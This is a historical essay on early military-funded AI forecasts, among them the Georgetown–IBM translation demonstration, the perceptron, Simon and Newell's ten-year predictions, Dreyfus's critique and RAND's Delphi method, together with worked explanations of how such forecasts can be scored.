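# Early forecasts of artificial intelligence for military use, and how they turned out

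## What the forecasters were predicting, and for whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, recognising objects and solving problems. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most of the public money for AI in the United States came from the Department of Defense. Defence agencies therefore had practical reasons to want to know how soon machines would be able to do these things, and they and the researchers they paid made many predictions. A capability forecast is a prediction that machines will be able to do a specific thing by some date, or with some probability. The early forecasts were about machines that could translate, see, plan, draw analogies and reason with common sense, and about how the armed forces would use such machines.

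The forecasts are hard to judge, partly because forecasters used words such as "plan" and "common sense" in technical senses. They also expressed their expectations in forms that need different tests, and often didn't say whether they meant a program in a laboratory or equipment used by troops.

### Who wanted to know, and why

The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force funded AI before it was an established field. As the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts, they supported most of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's early work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The Air Force also paid for nearly all of their Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. That money went through RAND, the think tank the Air Force had set up shortly after the Second World War.

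Military planners needed forecasts partly because their programmes lasted so long. Choosing a computer design in 1964 for equipment due to serve in 1985 involved a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down. In January 1964 two contractors began projecting computer and display technology for the planners of the Navy's tactical command and control system of 1970–1980. Command and control is the gathering of information and issuing of orders by which commanders direct forces. The Office of Naval Research's *ANTACCS Final Report* (1965) includes the contractors' work. The *MILDATA Study* (1965), done under an Army contract, covered the data processing that command systems would use between 1975 and 1985.

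Fear of surprise was another reason. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 caught the US government unprepared, and the Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) a few months later. In 1962 ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large field. IPTO's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to advanced command and control, but he asked for few dates. The National Research Council notes that Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI with few specific objectives.

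That freedom shrank after 1969. Lawrence Roberts, who took over IPTO that year, gave AI its own budget line, which had to be justified. Also in 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to military functions. Funding for the main university laboratories hardly fell, but IPTO's directors now had to explain what the armed forces would get for it. Similar questions reached the Defense Science Board, a standing committee of outside scientists and industrialists that advises the Pentagon's leadership on technology.

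These customers wanted different forecasts. A planner who designs a ship's computers around a machine that never arrives has wasted years, so he needs a cautious date. An agency worried about surprise wants the earliest date an opponent might have the technology. A manager defending a budget has a reason to describe useful results as near.

### Common sense, analogy and planning

Common-sense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people and events that people reach without instruction. A staff officer who reads that a bridge is down knows that the trucks due to cross it will be late, even though the message does not mention trucks. A machine that handles battlefield reports needs the same ability.

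*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958), presented at a symposium in November 1958, made the first detailed proposal for such a machine, the "advice taker". By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program holds facts in a logical notation: the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules, for instance that one can walk between places at home, and drive between places in the county if one is at the car. From 16 such premises, the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get the man to the airport. The last deduction triggers the first action.

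The hard part is finding those 16 premises among all the facts stored in the machine. McCarthy sketched a way of filing facts under the goals they serve, but he conceded that he had no complete answer, and he had not begun to program the system. He also warned that readers might not realise how far off human-like learning still was. Twelve years later, two of the field's leading figures, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, rated existing techniques as quite advanced on puzzles and games, but wrote that programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child" on problems that require some understanding of space, time or people's desires. Gevarter (1984), in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey for NASA, still listed common sense as the most difficult thing to model in a computer and did not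 expect a solution soon.

Analogical reasoning means solving or understanding a new case by mapping it onto the structure of a familiar one. A photo interpreter does this when he uses the layout of one missile site to recognise another that is larger, faces a different way and lacks a building. Thomas Evans, who worked at an Air Force laboratory in Massachusetts, described a program for a much tidier version of the task in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964). ANALOGY took intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five answers?"

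In one of his examples, A shows a dot above a triangle that contains a rectangle. In B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY first splits each drawing into parts, works out relations among them, such as "inside", "above" and "left of", and checks which parts match after being rotated, resized or reflected. It then writes a rule that turns A into B by removing the top object and moving the inner one to the left of the outer one. Finally, it loosens the rule just enough to fit C and one of the answers. If several loosened rules fit, it keeps the one that preserves most of the original.

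Evans estimated that the program could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 such questions on a standard test, where the median score of college-preparatory students ran from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. By that estimate, a machine was roughly level with high-school students at reasoning by analogy by 1964. But Evans had never run the program on a complete test. A person had to code every drawing by hand as lists of coordinates and curvatures, and on at least one problem the program chose a different answer from the one people favoured. The result was still impressive for its time, but comparing the program to a student gives only a loose idea of what it could do.

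A machine scouting hostile ground has to plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from its present situation to a goal. It has to choose a route, find another when the road is blocked and still get home. Stanford Research Institute (SRI) offered the Pentagon research on such machines. *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964) was an early proposal to the office that directed defence research. By December 1965, SRI was proposing machines for reconnaissance missions that people then thought required human intelligence, according to a summary reproduced in *1967 – "Shakey"* on the history site Cyberneticzoo.

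SRI's best-known planner was STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes described it in *STRIPS* (1970) while they were still programming it, and ARPA and NASA funded the work. STRIPS represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as where the robot and each box are. Each action has a matching "operator", which consists of a name, the conditions that must hold beforehand, and the action's effects, given as one list of statements to add to the description of the world and another of statements to delete.

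Suppose the robot is at *a*, a box is at *c*, and the goal is to have the box at *b*. The planner compares the goal with the present description, finds that the box is in the wrong place, and looks for an operator that would move it. Pushing the box from *c* to *b* would work, but the robot must first be at *c*. Getting the robot there becomes a new goal, which the operator for moving from *a* to *c* achieves. The resulting plan is to move the robot to *c* and then push the box to *b*.

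The two lists deal with what researchers call the frame problem. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to state explicitly everything that an action leaves unchanged, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot crosses the room. After each step, the system might have to prove again that a box had not moved. STRIPS treats anything an operator does not list as unchanged, which greatly reduces the search.

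### Four ways to state a forecast

Suppose that in 1965 someone forecasts a machine that finds bridges in aerial photographs, and specifies a test for it. Given 100 photographs that its builders have not seen, taken in ordinary weather, the machine must mark 95 per cent of the bridges and make no more than five false marks. This test is a resolution criterion, the rule for later judging whether the forecast was true. Suppose also that a machine first passes the test in 1984.

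The forecaster might have given a date, such as "by 1980". RAND collected forecasts of this form from panels of experts, using its Delphi method of repeated anonymous questionnaires. A dated forecast is easy to score, and this one would have been false because it was four years too early.

He might instead have given a probability by a date, say a 70 per cent chance by 1980. Now there is no simple verdict, because a 70 per cent forecast allows for failure. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

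Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. This forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 because the machine did not arrive in time; if it had, the score would have been (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25. A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's judgement, but with a hundred forecasts one can check whether about seven in ten of the events given a 70 per cent chance happened.

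Another kind of forecast is the scheduled milestone, such as "our project will have a bridge-finder in 1980, on $3 million a year". DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s relied on such milestones. They are partly forecasts and partly promises, and they depend on conditions such as funding. If Congress stops the funding in 1977, the missed milestone is poor evidence that the forecaster misjudged the technology. But if the project is funded every year and still doesn't produce the machine, the miss counts against the forecaster just as a wrong date would.

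Finally, the forecaster might have rated only a task's difficulty, as ARPA's planners did in 1975. On a scale from 1 (routine) to 5 (needs a breakthrough), he might have given finding bridges a 2 and planning supply convoys a 4. Ratings without dates can't be proved wrong in any given year, but we can check whether the tasks rated easier arrived first. A single pair of tasks is weak evidence, since a random guess would order it correctly half the time. Ten tasks with distinct ratings make 45 pairs, of which guessing would get 22 or 23 right on average, so getting 40 right would suggest skill.

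Without a resolution criterion, none of the four forms of forecast can be scored. "Machines will interpret aerial photographs by 1980" has a date but no test. In 1980 a defender could point to a program that finds bridges in a few clear pictures, a critic could point to the rooms full of analysts still doing the job by eye, and both would have their facts right. Real forecasts were often vaguer. Evans expected the processing of complex line drawings to be "of great practical importance in the near future". That is a reasonable remark in a technical paper, but it can't be scored because it has no year and no measure of importance.

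Even a numerical target does not always settle whether a project succeeded. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, wanting a system that would handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, Newell and Licklider among them, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the goals and, according to the National Research Council, may have exceeded them. But ARPA and the researchers had not worked out at the start exactly how to run the tests. Some people, including managers at the agency, concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA ended it without the five-year sequel Roberts had intended. When the agency returned to speech recognition in 1984, it first agreed the evaluation methods with the researchers.

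### Prototype, demonstration, fielded system

Many disputes over a forecast's accuracy are disagreements about what it means for a capability to exist. A laboratory prototype works for its builders, on material they chose or prepared. A demonstration shows outsiders the machine performing a task fixed in advance. Ordinary users rely on a fielded system in bad conditions, without its builders present.

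SRI's robot Shakey, for which Nilsson and Fikes designed STRIPS, was a successful prototype but nowhere near a machine that could reconnoitre enemy territory. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot with enough AI to navigate a set of rooms on its own. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, writes that it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects, with a limited ability to perceive its surroundings. Vision was one obstacle to reconnaissance. In 1970 Minsky and Papert reported that current vision systems worked well only in artificially clean scenes, with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections.

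Speech recognition did reach practical use, but slowly. In the later 1970s a program at IBM could recognise continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but it needed about an hour for each sentence. James and Janet Baker, who wrote that program, went on to found Dragon Systems. In 1997, 21 years after the ARPA demonstrations, the company launched a general-purpose dictation product with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Military use began with a narrower task. The National Research Council reports that DARPA supplied devices for Bosnia that turned spoken English phrases into corresponding phrases in Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

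Whether a forecast is judged right or wrong can depend on which stage of development is used to judge it. In the invented case, suppose the bridge-finder existed as a prototype in 1978, passed its demonstration in 1984 and reached the troops in 1995, while the convoy planner reached the same stages in 1974, 1986 and 1991.

| Invented forecast of 1965 | If a prototype counts | If a demonstration counts | If only fielding counts |
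|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-finding by 1980 | True | Four years too early | Fifteen years too early |
| 70 per cent chance by 1980 | Brier score 0.09 | Brier score 0.49 | Brier score 0.49 |
| Project milestone for 1980, with full funding | Met | Missed by four years | Missed by fifteen years |
| Bridge-finding easier than convoy planning | Wrong order | Right order | Wrong order |

A researcher who wrote "by 1980" probably meant a working program, while an officer who read it might well have pictured equipment he could order. If a forecast specifies a stage of development, it should be scored on that stage. Otherwise, it needs a separate score for each plausible reading.

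## Forecasts of the 1950s: translation, perceptrons and machines that think

### The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had prepared more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, but a few were about military matters, such as "A commander gets information over a telegraph". Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that machine translation has probably never had more widespread or influential publicity.

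Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. In 1949 he founded a Georgetown institute that trained linguists for government service. He went to the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic and came away convinced. Duncan Harkin of the Defense Department said at the conference that he believed his department would pay for projects. Machine translation appealed to the military because Soviet books, journals and newspapers were arriving in growing numbers and few Americans could read them.

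The computer's dictionary held 250 entries, and its program had six rules. The Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954), largely a reprint of IBM's press release, explains two of them. One reverses words, as in *gyeneral mayor*, the Russian for "major general". The dictionary gives *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the program reads a 110, it looks back for a 21, and if it finds one, it prints the two words in reverse order. The other rule chooses between meanings. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its tag, 141, makes the program check the tag on the word before. A 241 selects "about", and a 242 selects "of". *Nauka* ("science") has the tag 242, so *nauka o* becomes "science of".

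These rules were enough for every sentence in the demonstration because the Georgetown linguists had chosen the sentences, the vocabulary and the tags to fit one another. They had also given the instructions on paper to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials produced the right translations by following them. The demonstration was genuine, but it did not show whether the rules would work on sentences the linguists had not seen.

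Dostert said in the press release that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he thought that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in "important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He expected the work to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, where words have fewer meanings, and he guessed that scientific literature might need as many as 100 rule tags. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected to have a special translating machine in three to five years.

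Some newspapers went further. The *Christian Science Monitor* wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected, within a few years, "brains" that would translate all languages "with equal aplomb". The *New York Herald Tribune* promised a machine that could translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework" and would know which kind of taxi and apron the writer meant. No other paper carried that claim, and Hutchins suspects that the reporter made it up. Still, most of the optimism came from the organisers. They supplied the dates, and on the day they gave journalists the estimate that 100 rules would govern a vocabulary of 20,000 words. According to a newspaper report reproduced by Hutchins (1994), Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin also explained that they chose Russian because it was difficult, so a system that could translate it "could handle anything".

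That reasoning leaves out what makes translation hard. Going from 250 words to 20,000 multiplies the vocabulary by 80, and each added word brings new ambiguities. Rules also interfere with one another, and the number of pairs that might conflict rises from 15 with six rules to 4,950 with 100. The press release did hint at this difficulty, since it said that even the small experiment had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few reporters mentioned it.

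Dostert's deadline fell between January 1957 and January 1959. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the MIT conference, wrote in 1960 that early progress had created an illusion that a working system was close. He said researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes this passage in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and adds that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research in ten years.

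In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), convened by the National Academy of Sciences, reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes the finding from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

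Dostert's forecast was wrong by decades on any reading that would have mattered to an intelligence officer working through Soviet journals, although machines now translate such text routinely. He was talking about making current scientific literature readily available, and seven years after his later date ALPAC found no such capability. He had said only "may well be" and never defined an "important functional area", so some narrow success could be said to fulfil the forecast.

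### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958, four years after the translation demonstration, the Navy presented the "perceptron", a machine that was supposed to learn for itself. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed it with funding from the Office of Naval Research. In Washington, he showed reporters a simulation of it on an IBM 704. After about fifty attempts, the simulation could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

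A perceptron begins with sensors, for instance a grid of light-sensitive cells. Fixed connections, many of them random, join the sensors to a layer of association units, each of which is either on or off for a given picture. The machine multiplies each unit's state, *x* (1 for on, 0 for off), by an adjustable weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the sum is above a threshold, the machine outputs "right", and otherwise it outputs "left". In the standard form of the learning rule, the weights change only after a mistake. If the machine wrongly outputs "left", it adds 1 to the weight of every unit that was on. If it wrongly outputs "right", it subtracts 1.

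A very simple perceptron might have two association units, one that responds to a mark on the left and one that responds to a mark on the right. Both weights and the threshold start at zero. When the trainer shows a card marked on the right, the sum is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers "left". The right-hand unit's weight is then raised to 1. After that, a mark on the right gives a sum of 1 and a mark on the left gives 0, so the machine classifies both correctly. In a real perceptron, each unit responds to points scattered across the picture, so training takes longer. But if any set of weights sorts the training pictures correctly, the procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

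Learning from examples was a real advance, and it is easy to see why it appealed to the Navy. People could supply photographs of ships even though nobody could write down rules for recognising one. The newspapers printed far grander claims. On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* opened its report by saying that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Later in the article, Rosenblatt said it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious, but he gave no date. The opening sentence turned a remark about what was possible into an expectation and attributed it to the Navy.

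The article contained one testable forecast. The Navy said it would build a first perceptron able to read and write in about a year, for $100,000. Later models were supposed to recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly, but those predictions had no dates. Rosenblatt's group demonstrated its first purpose-built machine, the Mark I, in 1960. It could learn to tell simple shapes and letters apart, but could not read or write.

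Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained some of the difficulty in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The learning procedure finds good weights if they exist, but for many tasks they don't. The smallest case has two inputs, and the machine has to respond when exactly one of them is on. Call the threshold *t*. Four conditions must then hold:

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0, and the machine must stay silent, so 0 ≤ t.
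- With only the first on, it must respond, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second on, it must respond, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Together, the middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore, no amount of training can find weights that work.

Adding an association unit connected to both inputs solves this small example. Minsky and Papert showed that such fixes become impractical for large pictures. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit is connected to every point. It can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if some unit is connected to a number of points that grows with the size of the picture.

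Their proofs concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several trainable layers can easily solve the two-input problem, but Rosenblatt's rule does not specify how to adjust the middle layers. Muehlhauser cites Russell and Norvig as saying that funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs justified doubts about the Navy's simple design, but they did not rule out other machines that learn from examples.

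### The Air Force's date of 1980

J.C.R. Licklider, who later became the first director of IPTO, used a forecast of AI to argue for building partnerships between people and computers instead. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), a paper whose background work the Air Force Office of Scientific Research largely funded, cited a multidisciplinary group that had studied the Air Force's future research and development problems. The group estimated that AI would not enable machines alone to do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance" until 1980.

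Licklider didn't name the group. The most likely candidate is the Air Force's special summer study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, a biographical entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists it among the summer studies he took part in. The sponsor and dates fit, but that evidence is circumstantial. He also didn't explain how the group arrived at 1980, so the date could have been the group's considered judgement or just one member's guess.

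He didn't need it to be accurate. Licklider thought that it would take about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers. If machines could work alone from 1980, the partnership would be useful from 1965 until then:

1980 − 1965 = 15 years

He added that the 15 years might be "10 or 500". If AI arrived late, the partnership would be useful for longer, and only a very early arrival would make it a waste of effort. He also avoided a quarrel with AI enthusiasts by conceding that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future and arguing only about what to do in the meantime.

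In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. A record he kept of his own working time in 1957 gave some evidence that there was plenty of this routine work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. He admitted that one man's record was a small sample.

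In Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Les Earnest, who worked on Air Force intelligence systems, recalls a database at Strategic Air Command headquarters. By the time clerks had punched, checked and corrected incoming data, it was about three days old, although much of it was useful for only a few hours. Intelligence officers kept using paper. A machine that could reason about Soviet intentions would not have helped them much if it received the same stale data. They needed a computer that held current information and that they could question directly, and Licklider expected to have that much sooner than a machine that could reason.

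Whether the Air Force group was right depends partly on what it meant by "it would be 1980 before". It was right if it meant that nothing of the kind would happen earlier, but too optimistic if it expected such machines to exist in 1980. In *Licklider 1960*, a commentary written 64 years after the paper, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubted that machines had reached that point even then, because as far as he knew people still made the militarily significant decisions. But that is a harder test than the group's own, since a computer can solve a problem of military significance without having the authority to act on the answer.

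### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon made the best-known AI forecasts of the decade to a civilian audience. He gave the talk in November 1957 to specialists in operations research, which applies mathematics to problems of management and logistics, and he and Allen Newell published it early in 1958. As Dreyfus quotes them, there were four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
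- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon also said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a date.

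Rosenblatt tried to imitate networks of neurons. Simon and Newell treated thought as the manipulation of symbols and modeled intelligence on problem solving rather than learning. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later described the two approaches as rival schools, with the neural school relying on statistics and the symbolic school on logic. They place the start of the symbolic school at RAND in 1955.

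Symbolic programs of the time could already prove theorems and play chess. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems that its makers chose from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1956 a Los Alamos group's program played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board, and in 1957 a program for the IBM 704 played passably on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw repeated the predictions about theorems and music, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power needed.

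The chess prediction is easy to check, and it failed. At the deadline in November 1967, the best programs could play in amateur tournaments, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. No computer had found an important new theorem by the deadline either, and most psychologists were not stating their theories as programs. The music prediction is harder to score because Simon didn't specify how many critics had to be impressed. Simon and Newell chose the dates themselves and published them in a professional journal.

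Simon was more careful in 1960, though perhaps not as careful as his defenders suggest. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which again gives 1980. Muehlhauser points out that people usually quote this without its context. Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unusual problem solving and dealing with people face to face. But a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could also do, if the machine is more valuable elsewhere. So the context softens Simon's prediction about employment much more than his prediction about the machines.

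### Dreyfus's objection

RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to assess the AI research associated with Newell and Simon. According to Brey (2001), his connection to RAND was his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND issued his paper in December 1965 with a notice that the views were not its own.

He saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty across the field. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines had not done so by 1963. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, a translation researcher, expected that a device able to read a whole printed page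 would exist in about two years. Bar-Hillel later reported estimates that a reliable reader was five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard could foresee only machines that read very uniform material, such as ordinary typing.

Dreyfus blamed these disappointments on a bad inference from early successes. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. If a program solves the easiest 60 of 100 problems in three years, it should solve the other 40 in two more only if the same kind of work will solve them at the same rate. If they need something that the program lacks altogether, the first 60 are no evidence about when it will solve them.

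He then tried to show that the hard problems really were different. A program can translate word by word without using context, but it needs context to translate well. Context helps determine what each word means, but it is itself made of words whose meanings are still unsettled. He argued that a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. People avoid this problem because they can leave meanings vague until they need more precision.

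Dreyfus thought that an unlimited number of facts might matter in everyday life. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past races, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine would never finish if it checked every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. He believed that people keep such facts at the edge of awareness and notice them when they become important.

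He concluded from this that digital computers were probably near the limit of what they could do. He thought that translating ordinary language, like other tasks that depend on unstated context, would require an entirely different kind of computer. Until then he recommended combining human judgement with fast calculation, which in practice was much the same as what Licklider wanted.

### The replies

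AI researchers had already answered the claim that machine intelligence must have a limit. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's standard anthology in 1963, regarded intelligence as a continuum and wrote that nobody had produced evidence of a point on it that machines could not pass. Paul Armer of RAND accepted that machines might have an upper bound, but saw no sign that those of the time were close to it. Dreyfus replied that an alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold.

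The fullest reply came from Papert (1968), a year before his book with Minsky. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft MIT memo, he denied that the field was stagnating. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the art, not predicting. That is a fair reading of his sentence about chess, but he had also used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and that evidence was soon out of date.

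Papert also attacked Dreyfus's division between easy and hard kinds of problem. Dreyfus considered draughts suitable for computers and chess largely unsuitable. Papert took plausible averages of 7 legal moves per position in draughts and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, then requires examining 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in draughts and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. This difference is enormous, but it is one of quantity, and a faster computer or a better way of choosing moves can reduce it. In the horse race example, people also miss the decisive fact quite often, so Dreyfus was asking machines for an infallibility that no gambler has.

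Dreyfus and Papert argued partly over a proof that had been wrongly credited to a computer program. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for finding an elegant new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus mocked the claim because the proof dates back to about AD 300. Papert explained that the program had not found the proof. Minsky had arrived at it in 1956 by working through some proposed rules by hand, before anybody had written a program. As people retold the story, Minsky's rules became a program and the program became an inventive computer. This exaggeration spread among scientists rather than starting with reporters, and Dreyfus repeated the mistaken attribution even though he was looking for exaggeration.

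Papert defended Simon's honesty too. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the difficulties with chess, and of implying in a 1962 article that the championship was almost won. Papert replied that the article described an experiment in which people, not computers, followed a set of rules to find winning combinations. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon openly called the existing chess programs mediocre. Papert's argument is the stronger one on this charge. But he did not defend the ten-year predictions themselves, whose deadline had passed two months before the date on his memo.

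Dreyfus's warning about extrapolation still holds. Translation is the clearest case, because its researchers solved the simple problems first and mistook them for a fair sample. Muehlhauser calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. But the warning also applies to Dreyfus's own argument, because slow progress on hard problems between 1957 and 1965 was poor evidence about what digital computers would never do.

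He nearly saw one way past the boundary he had drawn. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a device that processed information as the brain does, but he thought the calculations would take prohibitively long. If the computers of the 1950s were too small for these tasks, Papert asked in his best question, what would happen with a thousand or a million times the capacity?

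## RAND's Delphi method and its 1964 forecast

The forecasters of the 1950s mostly gave personal opinions, and few explained how they had arrived at their dates. During the same decade, a group at RAND was developing the Delphi method, a more systematic way to use experts. RAND used it in 1963 and 1964 to ask when machines would translate languages, take over management decisions and do well on intelligence tests.

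### What the inventors wanted

RAND began by asking how well experts predict. In an early project, it tried to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers into one better than any single handicapper's. Racing was suitable because newspapers printed the experts' opinions every day and the results came within 24 hours. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces Delphi to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments to assess how well groups of experts could predict.

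Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who led the work, wanted the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Dalkey thought the method mattered because of what he called the "Advice Community", which *Delphi* describes as a miscellaneous collection of staff advisers and outside consultants who supply government and industry with predictions.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, presented the Delphi method as a stopgap until somebody had a proper theory of how technology develops. They pointed out that governments already made plans for ten to fifty years ahead, for instance when they bought weapons, and that those plans rested on intuition. Gordon and Helmer argued that planners who had to rely on intuition might as well collect it systematically from people who knew the subject. They also hoped that experts who had to give reasons for their dates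 might help to produce such a theory.

### How a Delphi panel works

The director of a Delphi study first chooses a panel and sends every member the same questions. Suppose he asks eleven experts for the year by which there is an even chance that a machine can find bridges in aerial photographs. In order, their answers are 1970, 1972, 1975, 1978, 1980, 1982, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2010 and "never".

The director then works out the median, or middle answer, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. Here the median is the sixth answer, 1982, and the interquartile range runs from the third answer, 1975, to the ninth, 1995. Because the median depends only on the order of the answers, it works even when they include "never", which can't be averaged with years.

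In the next round, the director sends the median and the range back to the panel without saying who gave which answer. He invites anyone outside the range to defend the answer or reconsider it. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which panelists outside the range have to explain their answers. The director passes the reasons on, also without names, and asks everyone to answer again. The median of the last round counts as the group's judgement.

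The anonymity is meant to remove some familiar problems with committees, where people give way to a persuasive speaker or a famous name, drift towards the majority, and hold on to opinions because they have already stated them in public. A panel member can change his mind privately without losing face. But he still knows what the majority thinks, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that this puts milder social pressure on him.

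That pressure can make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose that in the second round the three experts with the earliest dates all move to 1978, and the three with the latest all move to 1990, only because they dislike being outliers. The median stays at 1982, but the interquartile range shrinks from 20 years to 12. The panel now seems much surer, although nobody has learned anything new.

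### How many atomic bombs?

Dalkey and Helmer tried the method in the early 1950s by asking experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American industry. They published the results a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

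Their first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, with the highest estimate about twice the lowest instead of 100 times.

Some of this convergence could have come from real learning. An economist may know which factories matter most but little about how well a steel mill survives a blast, while a vulnerability specialist may know the reverse. If the questionnaires spread this knowledge among the panel, the later estimates should have been better than the early ones. Nobody could check, because the attack never took place. If the true number had been 1,000, it would have been inside the panel's first range and well outside its last, so the extra rounds would have made the group more confident in a worse estimate.

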